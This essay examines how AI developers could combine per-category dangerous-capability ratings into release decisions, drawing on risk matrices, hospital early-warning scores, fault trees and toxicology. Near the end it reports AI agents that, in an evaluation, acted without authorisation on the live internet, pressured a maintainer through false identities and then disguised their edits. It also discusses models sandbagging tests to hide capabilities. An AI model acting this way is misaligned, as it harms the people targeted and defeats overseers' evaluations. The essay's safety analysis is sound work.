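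He also suggested using continuous numbers. On a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical), his rough guess for GPT-4 Turbo was 2.1 for cybersecurity, 1.7 for CBRN, 1.5 for persuasion, 1.8 for autonomy and 2.2 for unknown unknowns. He mostly accepted that a model that exactly reaches Medium is fine to release, but not that every model just short of High is. Decimals would distinguish those two models, but if the overall rating is the highest number, a model with one 2.9 would still get the same rating as a model with four.

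The overall rating can still be the highest category, with no special rule for combinations, if the developer sets each threshold low enough to leave a margin for interactions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets one score out of 100 for hacking and another for autonomy, and that a certain attack becomes possible when the two add up to 120. Thresholds of 80 would let through a model that scores 79 on each, for a total of 158. Thresholds of 60 would rule the attack out, because any model below both must total less than 120.

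The lower gates also stop harmless models. A model that scores 65 in hacking and 10 in autonomy fails the hacking gate, even though its total of 75 is well below the 120 needed for the attack. This problem grows with the number of capabilities involved. If the attack drew on four scores and still needed a total of 120, the gates would have to drop to 30.

On OpenAI's four-level scale, the next gate below High is Medium. A developer that used it in every category could release only models rated Low in all of them, which would have ruled out all five models in the table. Lowering the gate in only one or two categories would be less restrictive, but it can't stop Q without also stopping R or S. Finer levels would allow a smaller margin, but OpenAI called even its existing thresholds speculative, and a small margin is useful only if the tests are precise enough to detect it.

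Each threshold's margin also has to account for the model's capabilities in other categories. Specialists setting the cybersecurity threshold should assume that the model has the highest level the gates permit in every other category. They may instead picture an attacker who gets help only with hacking. If more capability never makes a model safer, the most dangerous profile that can pass is the highest permitted level in every category, and the gates are low enough only if the developer would be willing to release a model with that profile. Under OpenAI's 2023 gates, that profile was Medium in all four categories, and OpenAI released deep research with those ratings.

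## Adding up or averaging the categories

The highest-category rule ignores every level below the top one. A developer that wants those levels to count could give each category's level a number and add them up. OpenAI's published frameworks don't do this, but the EU's Code of Practice lets each company decide how to judge overall risk, so a company could propose a sum. Hospitals already add up scores to spot patients who are getting worse, and researchers have tested this method on large numbers of patients.

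### How a weighted sum works

The developer picks a number, or code, for each level, and a weight for each category according to how much that category should count. The total is then

total = w₁c(x₁) + w₂c(x₂) + w₃c(x₃) + w₄c(x₄)

where x₁ to x₄ are the model's levels in the four categories, c(x) is the code for a level, and w₁ to w₄ are the weights. Cut-off values turn the total back into a level. For example, the developer might rate a model High overall if its total is 4 or more.

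The table shows the totals for the four invented models when every weight is 1, using two sets of codes for Low, Medium, High and Critical.

| | Total with codes 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total with codes 0, 1, 5, 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Model P (one High) | 2 | 5 |
| Model Q (four Mediums) | 4 | 4 |
| Model R (Mediums in cybersecurity and autonomy) | 2 | 2 |
| Model S (Mediums in CBRN and persuasion) | 2 | 2 |

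The choice of codes determines whether Q or P is rated the riskiest model, as with the two reviewers who numbered the levels differently.

With equal weights, P scores higher than Q exactly when the step from Low to High is more than four times the step from Low to Medium. The step to High is twice as large with the codes 0, 1, 2, 3 and five times as large with 0, 1, 5, 25. Choosing the codes therefore means deciding whether one High is worse than four Mediums.

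Changing the weights can also reverse the order. With the codes 0, 1, 2, 3, P's total exceeds Q's once cybersecurity has more weight than the other three categories combined. Choosing equal weights is also a judgment about risk, because it gives R and S the same total whatever the codes. That is right only if Medium ratings in cybersecurity and autonomy are exactly as dangerous as Medium ratings in CBRN and persuasion.

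### Why ordinal levels don't add up

A sum depends on the distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. If a conclusion changes when the levels are given different numeric codes in the same order, it depends on the choice of codes and not only on the levels. The ranking of P against Q changes in this way, but Q's total is at least as high as R's and S's with any correctly ordered codes and any positive weights.

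Risk analysts have long had this problem with risk matrices, tables that combine a rating for how often something happens with a rating for how bad it is. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix's ranking often doesn't reflect an underlying numerical ranking, although the blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) describes a widespread belief that it does. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, and can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

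For example, suppose a company scores the yearly likelihood of a hazard as 1 (below 1%), 2 (1% to 10%) or 3 (above 10%), and the damage as 1 (below $10 million), 2 ($10 million to $100 million) or 3 (above $100 million). A hazard with a 9% chance of causing $90 million in damage scores 2 + 2 = 4. A hazard with an 11% chance of causing $11 million in damage scores 3 + 2 = 5, but its expected damage is about $1.2 million, compared with $8.1 million for the hazard that scored lower.

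Adding up AI risk levels has the same weakness, since four borderline Mediums and four strong ones have the same total.

Multiplying ratings is even less reliable. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a product could fail and rate each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number". A severe failure that is rare and easy to detect (10 × 2 × 2) and a minor one that is rare and hard to detect (2 × 2 × 10) both score 40. The order can also depend on where the numbering starts. A failure rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40 and ranks above one rated 4, 3 and 3, which scores 36. If the engineers number the same ratings from 0 to 9 instead, the scores become 9 and 12, and the order reverses.

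Multiplying the levels might capture how capabilities can make each other more dangerous, but the result depends on how the levels are numbered. If they run from 1 to 4, Q's product is 16 and P's is 3. If they run from 0 to 3, a single Low makes the whole product zero, so a model rated Critical in three categories and Low in the fourth would appear to pose no risk.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ordinal ratings with fully quantitative assessments that use probability distributions and scales on which twice the number means twice the amount. Adding the scores would then be valid, but this approach requires quantitative risk estimates, which Koessler and colleagues consider too unreliable for AI at present.

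### How an average hides a dangerous category

A developer might divide the total by the number of categories to put the result on the same scale as the levels. With the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3, Q scores 1 (Medium), while P, R and S each score 0.5, halfway between Low and Medium. P can carry out a serious cyberattack, but averaging its High with three Lows brings its score below Medium.

Averaging can let low scores compensate for even a Critical one. A model that is Critical in cybersecurity and Low in the other three categories scores 0.75, which rounds to Medium. Under OpenAI's 2023 gates, a developer could release it, even though it could find and exploit unknown flaws in all software without human help. Adding a fifth category in which the model was Low would lower the average to 0.6.

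The developer can reduce compensation by giving the higher levels much larger codes. With codes of 0, 1, 5 and 25, the same model averages 6.25, which is above the code for High. But Q still averages Medium whatever the codes or weights, because all four of its categories have the same level. An averaging rule is therefore never stricter than the highest-category rule, and it can let through a model that the highest-category rule would stop.

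An average is more useful for describing models than for deciding whether to release them. If the levels are coded 0, 1, 2 and 3, the averages for OpenAI's five models would rise with the number of Medium ratings, from 0.25 for GPT-4o to 1 for deep research.

### A sum that reproduces the highest-category rule

A sum doesn't have to allow compensation, because the developer can set the cut-offs freely. Take the codes 0, 1, 5, 25 with equal weights, and use the codes themselves as cut-offs, so that a total of 1 is Medium, 5 is High and 25 is Critical. With four categories, this gives exactly the same overall rating as the highest-category rule:

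- If every category is Low, the total is 0, and a single Medium brings it to at least 1.
- If no category is above Medium, the total is at most 4, and a single High brings it to at least 5.
- If no category is above High, the total is at most 20, and a single Critical brings it to at least 25.

Each code is more than four times the one below it, so four ratings at lower levels can't add up to a higher one. With five categories this would fail, since five Mediums would total 5 and count as High.

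The developer can now make the rule stricter by lowering the cut-off for High. Each step brings in models with fewer Mediums.

| Total needed for High | Profiles rated High or above | Which of OpenAI's five models would be High |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any category at High or above | None |
| 4 | Also four Mediums | Deep research |
| 3 | Also three Mediums | Deep research and o3-mini |
| 2 | Also two Mediums | Deep research, o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4.5 |

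A cut-off of 4 blocks P and Q while letting R and S through, which neither the highest-category rule nor separate gates can do. It changes the rating of only one of the 256 possible profiles, the one with four Mediums. The developer could also state this rule without codes, by saying that a model is High if any category is High or if all four are Medium.

In this form, the sum is a count of Mediums, which avoids most of the problem with distances between levels. It still assumes that a Medium adds the same amount of danger in every category. A rule based on this count can't stop R without also stopping S, so a developer worried about hacking combined with autonomy, but not about biology combined with persuasion, needs unequal weights.

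Unequal weights can handle that case. For example, a Medium could count for 3 in cybersecurity and autonomy and for 1 in CBRN and persuasion, a High could count for 6 in any category, and the cut-off for an overall High could be 6. R then scores 6 and is rated High, while S scores only 2. A model with o3-mini's three Mediums scores 5, which is still below the cut-off. An additive score can therefore single out one dangerous pair of capabilities, but it may not be able to single out two such pairs.

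### Two dangerous pairs that no sum can express

Suppose a model rated Medium in both cybersecurity and autonomy is dangerous, because it can carry an attack through many steps. Suppose a model rated Medium in both CBRN and persuasion is also dangerous, because it can design a harmful experiment and convince a laboratory to approve it. Finally, suppose Medium ratings in both cybersecurity and CBRN are acceptable, as are Medium ratings in both autonomy and persuasion, because no realistic attack depends on either pair.

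Let a, b, c and d be the amounts that a Medium adds to the total, compared with a Low, in cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy, and set the total for four Lows at zero. If t is the cut-off, the score has to meet four conditions:

| Categories at Medium, with the rest Low | Supposed result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and autonomy (Model R) | Dangerous | a + d ≥ t |
| CBRN and persuasion (Model S) | Dangerous | b + c ≥ t |
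| Cybersecurity and CBRN | Acceptable | a + b < t |
| Persuasion and autonomy | Acceptable | c + d < t |

Adding the two conditions for the dangerous pairs gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2t, while adding the two for the acceptable pairs gives a + b + c + d < 2t. These can't both be true, so no additive score with a single cut-off can give all four results.

The proof makes no assumption about the size of a, b, c and d, so using different weights or different codes for each category won't help. Multiplying the codes doesn't help either, as long as none is negative and the cut-off is positive. Multiplying the two dangerous pairs' products together gives the same result as multiplying the two acceptable pairs' products together, which leads to the same contradiction.

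A sum can get at most three of the four pairs right here. If a Medium counts for 1 in cybersecurity and CBRN and for 3 in persuasion and autonomy, a cut-off of 4 blocks both dangerous pairs and allows cybersecurity with CBRN. But persuasion with autonomy scores 6, so the developer would block a model it considers acceptable. Other weights would give the wrong result for a different pair, and some would allow a dangerous model.

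The same problem arises in other cases. Four categories make six pairs, and each pair may be dangerous or acceptable, which gives 64 possible patterns. An additive score can reproduce 46 of them. It can't reproduce the other 18 because, in each, the four categories can be split into two dangerous pairs and also into two acceptable pairs.

Whether the real dangers form one of those 18 patterns depends on facts about attacks and can't be determined mathematically. But a developer that uses a sum should list the pairs of capabilities it considers dangerous and check that the sum can express them. If it can't, the developer could add a term for a particular pair, although the score would then no longer be a sum of separate category scores.

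### When addition is sound

Adding risks across categories works when they are all measured in the same unit. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company can express different risks, such as cyber and CBRN risks, in a common unit like expected deaths or dollars of damage. If a model adds 30 expected deaths a year through cyberattacks and 50 through biological weapons, the total is 80, provided that no death is counted in both figures. This is true even if the two kinds of attack tend to happen together, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

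Koessler and colleagues give an example from US spaceflight. Regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same overall. A launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the other dangers would have failed the old test, but it passes the new one with a total of 70. The low risks from toxic release and blast offset the high risk from debris, which is reasonable here because the regulators are adding amounts of risk.

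For AI, the hard part is removing the overlaps. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that their risk categories can overlap, since someone could use a highly autonomous model to help with a cyberattack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cybersecurity team estimates 40 expected deaths a year and the autonomy team 25, and both figures include the same 10 deaths from attacks that the model runs by itself. The correct total is 55, but adding the two figures gives 65. The total could also be too low, because both teams will leave those attacks out if each imagines a model with only the capability it is testing.

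The developer can avoid both mistakes by adding up threat scenarios instead of categories, counting each scenario once. A threat scenario describes a path from the model's capabilities to a severe harm. Raman and colleagues recommend testing how capabilities interact, which could help estimate the risk from scenarios that require several capabilities.

Adding scenarios also avoids the problem of the two dangerous pairs. Suppose one scenario causes 100 expected deaths if cybersecurity and autonomy are both Medium, and none if either is Low. Another does the same for CBRN and persuasion. With a limit of just under 100 deaths, the developer would stop R and S but allow the two mixed pairs, which score zero. Q would score 200. This works because each scenario includes the interaction between its categories, so a Medium in cybersecurity no longer adds a fixed amount. But someone has to identify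 the scenarios first, since a combination nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total.

Expected deaths also leave out how the harm is distributed. A certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both count as one expected death. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill several, and a developer worried about catastrophes would probably want to do the same.

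If four risks are measured in the same unit and don't interact, their sum is at most four times the largest. This difference is small compared with the disagreement over how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Estimates of AI risk are also weak, because there have been few incidents to learn from and analysts must rely on models and expert judgement. A developer would therefore gain more from finding a missing scenario than from using the sum of its estimates instead of the largest.

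### Evidence from hospitals

Many hospitals add up points for a patient's vital signs using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians in London published in 2012. Nurses record breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and consciousness. Each sign gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. Under the original rules, nurses called a doctor if the total reached 5 or if any single sign scored 3. This combined a sum with a separate check for single extreme values, much like an AI rule that counts Medium ratings but also stops any model with a High rating.

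Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, tested whether the single-sign alarm was worth having. For 942,887 sets of observations from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth, England, they checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went unexpectedly into intensive care within 24 hours. The hospital didn't use the single-sign alarm at the time, so the researchers could compare the two rules on the same records.

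| | Total of 5 or more | Total of 5 or more, or any sign scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a doctor per day | 220 | 307 |
| Adverse outcomes detected per day | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Share of adverse outcomes detected | 93.6% | 96.3% |

The single-sign alarm would have added 87 calls a day, a 40% increase, and detected one more adverse outcome about every 11 days. That is nearly 1,000 extra calls for each additional outcome detected, compared with about 74 calls per outcome with the total alone.

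The total also predicted danger better than any single sign. Patients with a total of 5 had about four times the risk of patients whose total of 3 came from one extreme sign, although the original rules treated both groups the same. At a given total, patients with an extreme sign seemed to be at slightly higher risk than patients with several mild ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The one exception among the single signs was a temperature of 35°C or below, which carried a higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total of 5.

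The Royal College of Physicians (2017) cited these results when it revised the score. Under its *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a single sign scoring 3 still triggers an urgent ward response, but it now ranks below a total of 5. The College also objected to systems that use only single-sign alarms, because a patient can reach a total of 12, and be at very high risk, without one extreme value. That patient corresponds to Model Q. The College cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions in which NEWS distinguished well between patients, while 44 sets of single-sign criteria tended to produce many alarms.

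*Predicting Outcome in Acute Respiratory Admissions*, a later study by Forster, McKeever and colleagues, found a similar trade-off in more than 7,000 admissions for lung disease in Nottingham. An alarm at a total of 5 or more caught 87% of the observations that were followed by death within 24 hours. Adding the single-sign alarm raised this to 89%, but the share of other observations that correctly raised no alarm fell from 72% to 67%.

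These studies may understate the danger of single extreme signs. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledged that staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and that one very abnormal sign might worry them more than several mild ones. If so, doctors may have treated those patients in time to prevent the outcome. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, found that staff in Nottingham did respond more to extreme signs. Observations with a total of 5 led to an urgent review by a doctor 6.8% of the time if they included an extreme sign, and 2.3% of the time if they didn't. The study measured what staff decided, so it can't show whether they were right.

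Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, argue that alarms triggered by a single sign are better than a summed score. At their US hospital, any one of 14 warning signs brought a team to the bedside. Of 182 patients who triggered an alarm, 87% would have had a total of 4 or less on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), yet two thirds moved to a higher level of care.

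This is weak evidence against sums. All 182 patients were in the study because a single-sign alarm had gone off, so the study excluded anyone with many mild abnormalities and no alarm. The researchers also reconstructed the NEWS totals afterwards from the signs that had triggered the alarm, and nearly half of those signs had no equivalent in NEWS, so the totals would tend to be low. The study does suggest that a score can fail because it leaves out important signs, which would be a problem for any rule for combining signs.

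### Why the hospital results transfer poorly to AI

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) works because researchers could check its points against what happened to patients. In Portsmouth there were about three adverse outcomes a day, enough to show that the risk roughly doubled with each extra point. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so nobody can check whether a Medium rating for autonomy should count for one point or three.

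A points system that works for one group may also work less well for another. Forster and colleagues found that a total of 5 or more identified 87% of the observations followed by death among all their patients, but only 77% among patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, whose vital signs are often abnormal to begin with. A new AI model may likewise differ from earlier ones in ways that nobody has measured.

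The signs in NEWS also differ in kind from AI capabilities. Fast breathing, a fast pulse and low blood pressure are often effects of the same illness, so several mild abnormalities are evidence that the illness is serious. Several Medium ratings might similarly be evidence that a model is generally capable. But an attacker uses capabilities as tools, and the danger depends on whether the model has the particular ones the attack needs. The problem of the two dangerous pairs therefore matters more for AI than for patients.

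Mistakes also have different consequences. If it had used the total alone, the Portsmouth hospital would have missed 6.4% of adverse outcomes. That may be tolerable on a ward, where nurses measure the patient again within hours and can call a doctor if they are worried. Missing the same share of catastrophic AI models would be much worse, because a developer may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

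False alarms, however, are easier for a developer to handle. Jarvis and colleagues opposed the single-sign alarm because of the workload, but a developer has far fewer models to rate than a hospital has patients. It could carefully review a model whenever any category was High, even if it also used a sum. The hospital results are therefore not a good reason to drop the single-category gates.

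## Finding the combinations of capabilities that create new risk

A developer needs to know which combinations of capabilities are dangerous before it can write a rule for them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, predicted that the riskiest scenarios would involve several such capabilities together, and called for research to identify those combinations.

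Checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of capabilities grows. Four categories give 11 combinations of two or more, but ten narrower capabilities would give 1,013, many of which wouldn't match any attack that anyone can describe. It is easier to start with a harm and work backwards to the capabilities it requires.

### Listing the steps of a threat scenario

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) divides risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building maps the route from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation then assigns probabilities and amounts of damage to the steps. Finding combinations requires only scenario building. Jackson and colleagues note that building the model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions and shows which steps are hardest for an attacker.

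For cyberattacks, a developer can start from an existing list of stages. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a seven-stage model that runs from studying the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical attack patterns, and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. According to Jackson and colleagues, CBRN, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent of the standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

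For each step, the reviewers should record which capability supplies it, the lowest level that would be enough, and who else could do it. In the example below, an attacker wants to get into a company's network and stay there long enough to cause serious damage. The steps are deliberately general and the levels are invented.

| Step | Capability | Lowest level assumed to be enough | Who else could supply it |
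|---|---|---|---|
| Get in by deceiving an employee | Persuasion | Medium | An experienced fraudster |
| Or get in through a technical flaw | Cybersecurity | High | A highly skilled hacker |
| Gain control of the important systems | Cybersecurity | Medium | A hacker of ordinary skill |
| Keep the operation going for weeks without supervision | Model autonomy | Medium | A team working in shifts |

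The levels are the hardest part to fill in. In OpenAI's 2023 scheme, Medium in persuasion meant writing roughly as convincingly as a typical human, and we can't infer from that whether the model could fool an employee in a conversation. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a general problem. Most evaluations are designed to give repeatable results for comparing models, so it's hard to infer from their scores how well a model would perform each step of a real attack. Reviewers may therefore need to test a step directly instead of relying on the category level.

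### Drawing the steps as a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. Engineers use it to study how several smaller failures could together cause a major one, such as an accident at a nuclear reactor. The causes are joined by AND where the event needs all of them, and by OR where any one is enough. In the example, a model can carry out the whole attack if it meets these three conditions:

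- It can get in (persuasion at Medium or above, OR cybersecurity at High or above), AND
- it can gain control (cybersecurity at Medium or above), AND
- it can keep going (autonomy at Medium or above).

A "minimal cut set" is a set of causes that together produce the event, with none that could be removed. This tree has two such sets. The first is Medium in each of persuasion, cybersecurity and autonomy. The second is High in cybersecurity and Medium in autonomy, and it doesn't need persuasion because the model can get in through a technical flaw.

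| | Steps the model can't supply | Can it carry out the attack alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | Keeping the operation going | No |
| Model Q | None | Yes |
| Model R | Getting in | No |
| Model S | Gaining control, and keeping the operation going | No |

Q is the only one of the four that can do everything, yet it passes OpenAI's 2023 release gate. Of the 16 profiles with no category above Medium, only Q's and the same profile with Low in CBRN meet the conditions. A stricter gate that blocked Medium in any category would stop 15 of the 16.

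The result depends heavily on the assumed levels. If gaining control actually requires High in cybersecurity, the ordinary release gate already stops every model that can carry out the attack. Reviewers who disagree about Q should therefore start with the hardest step.

A fault tree can also include probabilities, but multiplying them as if they were independent can make a dangerous combination look much less likely than it is. Suppose the reviewers think there is a 50% chance that a model is good enough at each of the three steps. The chance that it can do all three is 12.5% if the probabilities are independent, but 50% if one underlying ability determines all three. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although AI capabilities tend to improve together. For example, a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

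The method also misses a combination if nobody thinks of the scenario. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues say that many current approaches may give only a lower bound on the risk. As a partial remedy, they describe having assessors work through a structured list of capabilities, areas of knowledge and kinds of impact. The assessors trace routes forwards from what the model can do and backwards from the possible harms, and consider how the items on the list interact. This is slower than picking a few well-known attacks, but more likely to find an unfamiliar one.

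### Accumulation, conjunction and weakened safeguards

The intrusion is a conjunction, because each capability supplies a step the attack needs. Capabilities can also accumulate, when each adds to the same harm and would cause some of it alone. For example, better writing, translation and research on victims would each make a fraud campaign more productive. Finally, one capability can weaken the safeguards against another, as when a model that is good at deception hides its biology capabilities from testers.

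Imagining that one capability is taken away helps to tell these cases apart. If the capabilities accumulate, the harm becomes smaller. If they form a conjunction, that route to the harm disappears. If the removed capability was weakening a safeguard, the safeguard works again, but the dangerous ability remains.

#### How small effects accumulate

Toxicologists have studied accumulation in detail. In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone estrogen, using yeast cells engineered to respond to it. They estimated the concentration at which each chemical would produce 1% of the maximum effect, then mixed all eight at half those concentrations. The mixture had a clear effect, even though the effect of each chemical alone was too small to measure, according to Kortenkamp's talk about the experiment, *Endocrine Disruption*.

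The chemicals all activate the same receptor, so the mixture acted like a larger dose of a single chemical, without any of them making the others more potent. The effect was still much larger than the sum of the eight separate effects, because the response to these chemicals can rise faster than the dose. As a simplified example, if the effect grew with the square of the dose, a chemical at half its 1% dose would have an effect of 0.25%, and eight of these would add up to 2%. But the combined dose would be four times the 1% dose, so the mixture's effect would be 16%.

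A later experiment found the same pattern in live fish. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* reports that a mixture of chemicals produced an effect of more than 50%, even though each chemical had no effect on its own at the concentration used. Kortenkamp's *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails*, a review completed in 2006, concluded that adding up doses predicts the combined effect of hormone-disrupting chemicals in the same category, such as those that imitate estrogen.

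This research also shows that a test can miss a real effect. Toxicologists define the "no observed effect" level as the highest tested dose whose result they can't statistically distinguish from no exposure. Kortenkamp estimated that, at this level, one form of the pesticide DDT still produced about 9% of its maximum effect in a laboratory test. Similarly, an AI model below a risk threshold may still give an attacker some help.

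Small effects can add up even when their causes act independently. Kortenkamp calculated that 100 chemicals with an effect of 1% each would have a combined effect of 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Four such chemicals would have a combined effect of only about 4%, so small risks can add up less in a scheme with four risk categories.

The chemicals in the yeast experiment were interchangeable, so more of one could make up for less of another. But in the intrusion, persuasive writing can't make up for being unable to control the systems once inside. The experiment is a good reason to count small contributions to the same harm, but it isn't evidence that moderate AI capabilities are dangerous together when a harm requires each of them.

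#### How one capability can weaken a safeguard

A safeguard adds another AND condition to the fault tree, because the attack succeeds only if the model has the capabilities and the safeguard fails. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous answers. If the model becomes good enough at disguising its answers that the filter misses 1 in 10, ten times as many get through, even though the model's dangerous knowledge hasn't changed.

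Raman and colleagues are especially concerned about models that deceive their evaluators, since deception could hide a danger in any category. A model might deliberately do badly on biology tests, pass its review, and later help a terrorist create a pathogen. They consider methods for detecting such deception too immature to rely on, so they suggest testing whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use. Guessing would give a score of about 50%. They would treat a score of 60% or more as an intolerable risk unless there was strong evidence that the model was aligned, although they call this threshold preliminary.

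Deception affects an overall rating mainly by making the model's other scores less trustworthy. A Low in CBRN is not very reassuring if the model may have known it was being tested. In the intrusion example, by contrast, the reviewers trust all the scores and ask what the capabilities can do together.

### Evidence from AI systems

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. It recommends assessing how the abilities interact in the system that people will use. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about moderate levels of ability.

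Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges that focused on the bottlenecks they had identified. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. These scores are out of date because newer models are much more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. They found that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting flaws and paid less attention to other stages where AI showed potential, such as studying the target, avoiding detection and keeping access. A cybersecurity level based mostly on exploits could therefore miss some steps in a fault tree.

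The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a clearer example of combined capabilities in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI staff ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, AI agents went beyond the exercise and took unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

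In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Much like the invented intrusion, this sustained effort combined technical work with deception. It failed because a maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

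AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without breaking the rules. AISI can't yet say how likely the behaviour is under other conditions, or how far the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

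The incident shows that a capable model may combine technical and social methods without anyone telling it to. A score for technical hacking alone would not measure the social methods. The incident does not show that moderate capabilities are dangerous in combination, because both models were already strong in single categories, particularly cybersecurity, and a gate on that category alone might have stopped them.

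A direct test would vary the capabilities separately and together, as toxicologists routinely do with chemicals. For example, *Analysis of individual and combined estrogenic effects of bisphenol, nonylphenol and diethylstilbestrol* (Mao, Song and colleagues, 2019) used factorial analysis to separate the effects of each chemical from the effects of their combinations in young rats.

In an AI version, to use invented numbers, testers might find that an attack succeeds 0% of the time when the model has neither hacking skill nor autonomy, 2% with hacking skill alone, 1% with autonomy alone and 20% with both. If the two effects only added up, the success rate with both would be 3%, so the other 17 percentage points would come from the combination. There doesn't appear to be a published study that varies AI capabilities jointly in this way, though one may exist.

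Such a study would be difficult because newer models tend to improve at many things at once, so comparing an old model with a new one doesn't isolate any single capability. Testers could instead test one model under different conditions. To vary autonomy, for example, they could limit how long the model works before a person has to give it new instructions.

### When someone else supplies the missing capability

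One objection is that an attacker doesn't need a single model with every capability. An attacker with Model R could hire a fraudster to get past the staff, or use Model S to write the messages, since R and S together have all of Q's Medium ratings. If so, stopping Q while releasing R and S seems inconsistent.

The usual reply is that having all the necessary capabilities in one model makes the attack cheaper and lets less skilled people carry it out. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could sharply reduce the cost of the difficult stages. For example, finding a previously unknown flaw can take an expert months, and such costs have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

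An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out the intrusion. One in ten can deceive employees, one in ten has the technical skill, and one in ten can keep a long operation going, whether personally or by hiring someone. Assume these abilities are independent.

| Models the attackers can use | What they must supply themselves | Number who could carry out the attack |
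|---|---|---|
| None | Deception, technical skill and a long operation | 1 |
| S | Technical skill and a long operation | 10 |
| R | Deception | 100 |
| P | A long operation | 100 |
| Q | Nothing | 1,000 |
| R and S | Nothing, if they can make the models work together | 1,000 |

The reply therefore works well against the point about hired help, because ten times as many people could carry out the attack with Q as with R, even though R's users are free to recruit a fraudster. It is weaker against the point about a second model, because passing work between two models is probably much easier than finding a trustworthy accomplice.

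There is some evidence that separate AI systems can build on each other's work. In the AISI incident, one agent left accounts and other materials online with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. Raman and colleagues cite research in which a group of openly available models outperformed single specialised models on various tasks. They warn that testing each model individually may underestimate the risk.

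A developer can allow for this by marking a step as already available if attackers can easily get it from another model. If convincing messages are easy to get elsewhere, the example no longer requires persuasion. Medium ratings in cybersecurity and autonomy, the pair that OpenAI's 2025 framework links, are then enough, so R becomes as worrying as Q. The developer would therefore need to update its list of dangerous combinations regularly as other models improve, even if its own model stayed the same.

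A developer might instead argue that its model adds little risk because other models are already available. Raman and colleagues warn against relying on this argument, especially for models that anyone can download, which the developer can't withdraw after release. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than those already available, the total risk can keep growing even though no single release seems to add much.

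## Writing a rule that takes combinations into account

Many rules can't rate a model above its highest category level, whatever weights the developer chooses. In *Aggregation functions for decision making*, Marichal (2009) calls a rule "internal" if its result never lies below the lowest score or above the highest. The maximum, the median and the usual averages are all internal. None of them can rate Model Q above Medium, because Q is Medium in every category. They can't rate Models R and S above Medium either.

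This limit makes sense for some evaluations. Marichal considers it unnatural for an overall score to be higher than the highest score it combines. For example, if four examiners mark the same essay and none of them gives it more than 70, an overall mark of 80 would be strange.

But the examiners all judge the same essay, whereas the risk categories cover different abilities. The individual category levels may not reflect the harm from an intrusion that requires hacking, persuasion and autonomy together. Even if the abilities don't interact, the overall risk can exceed the risk in every category because there are more ways for something to go wrong.

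### Giving weights to groups of categories

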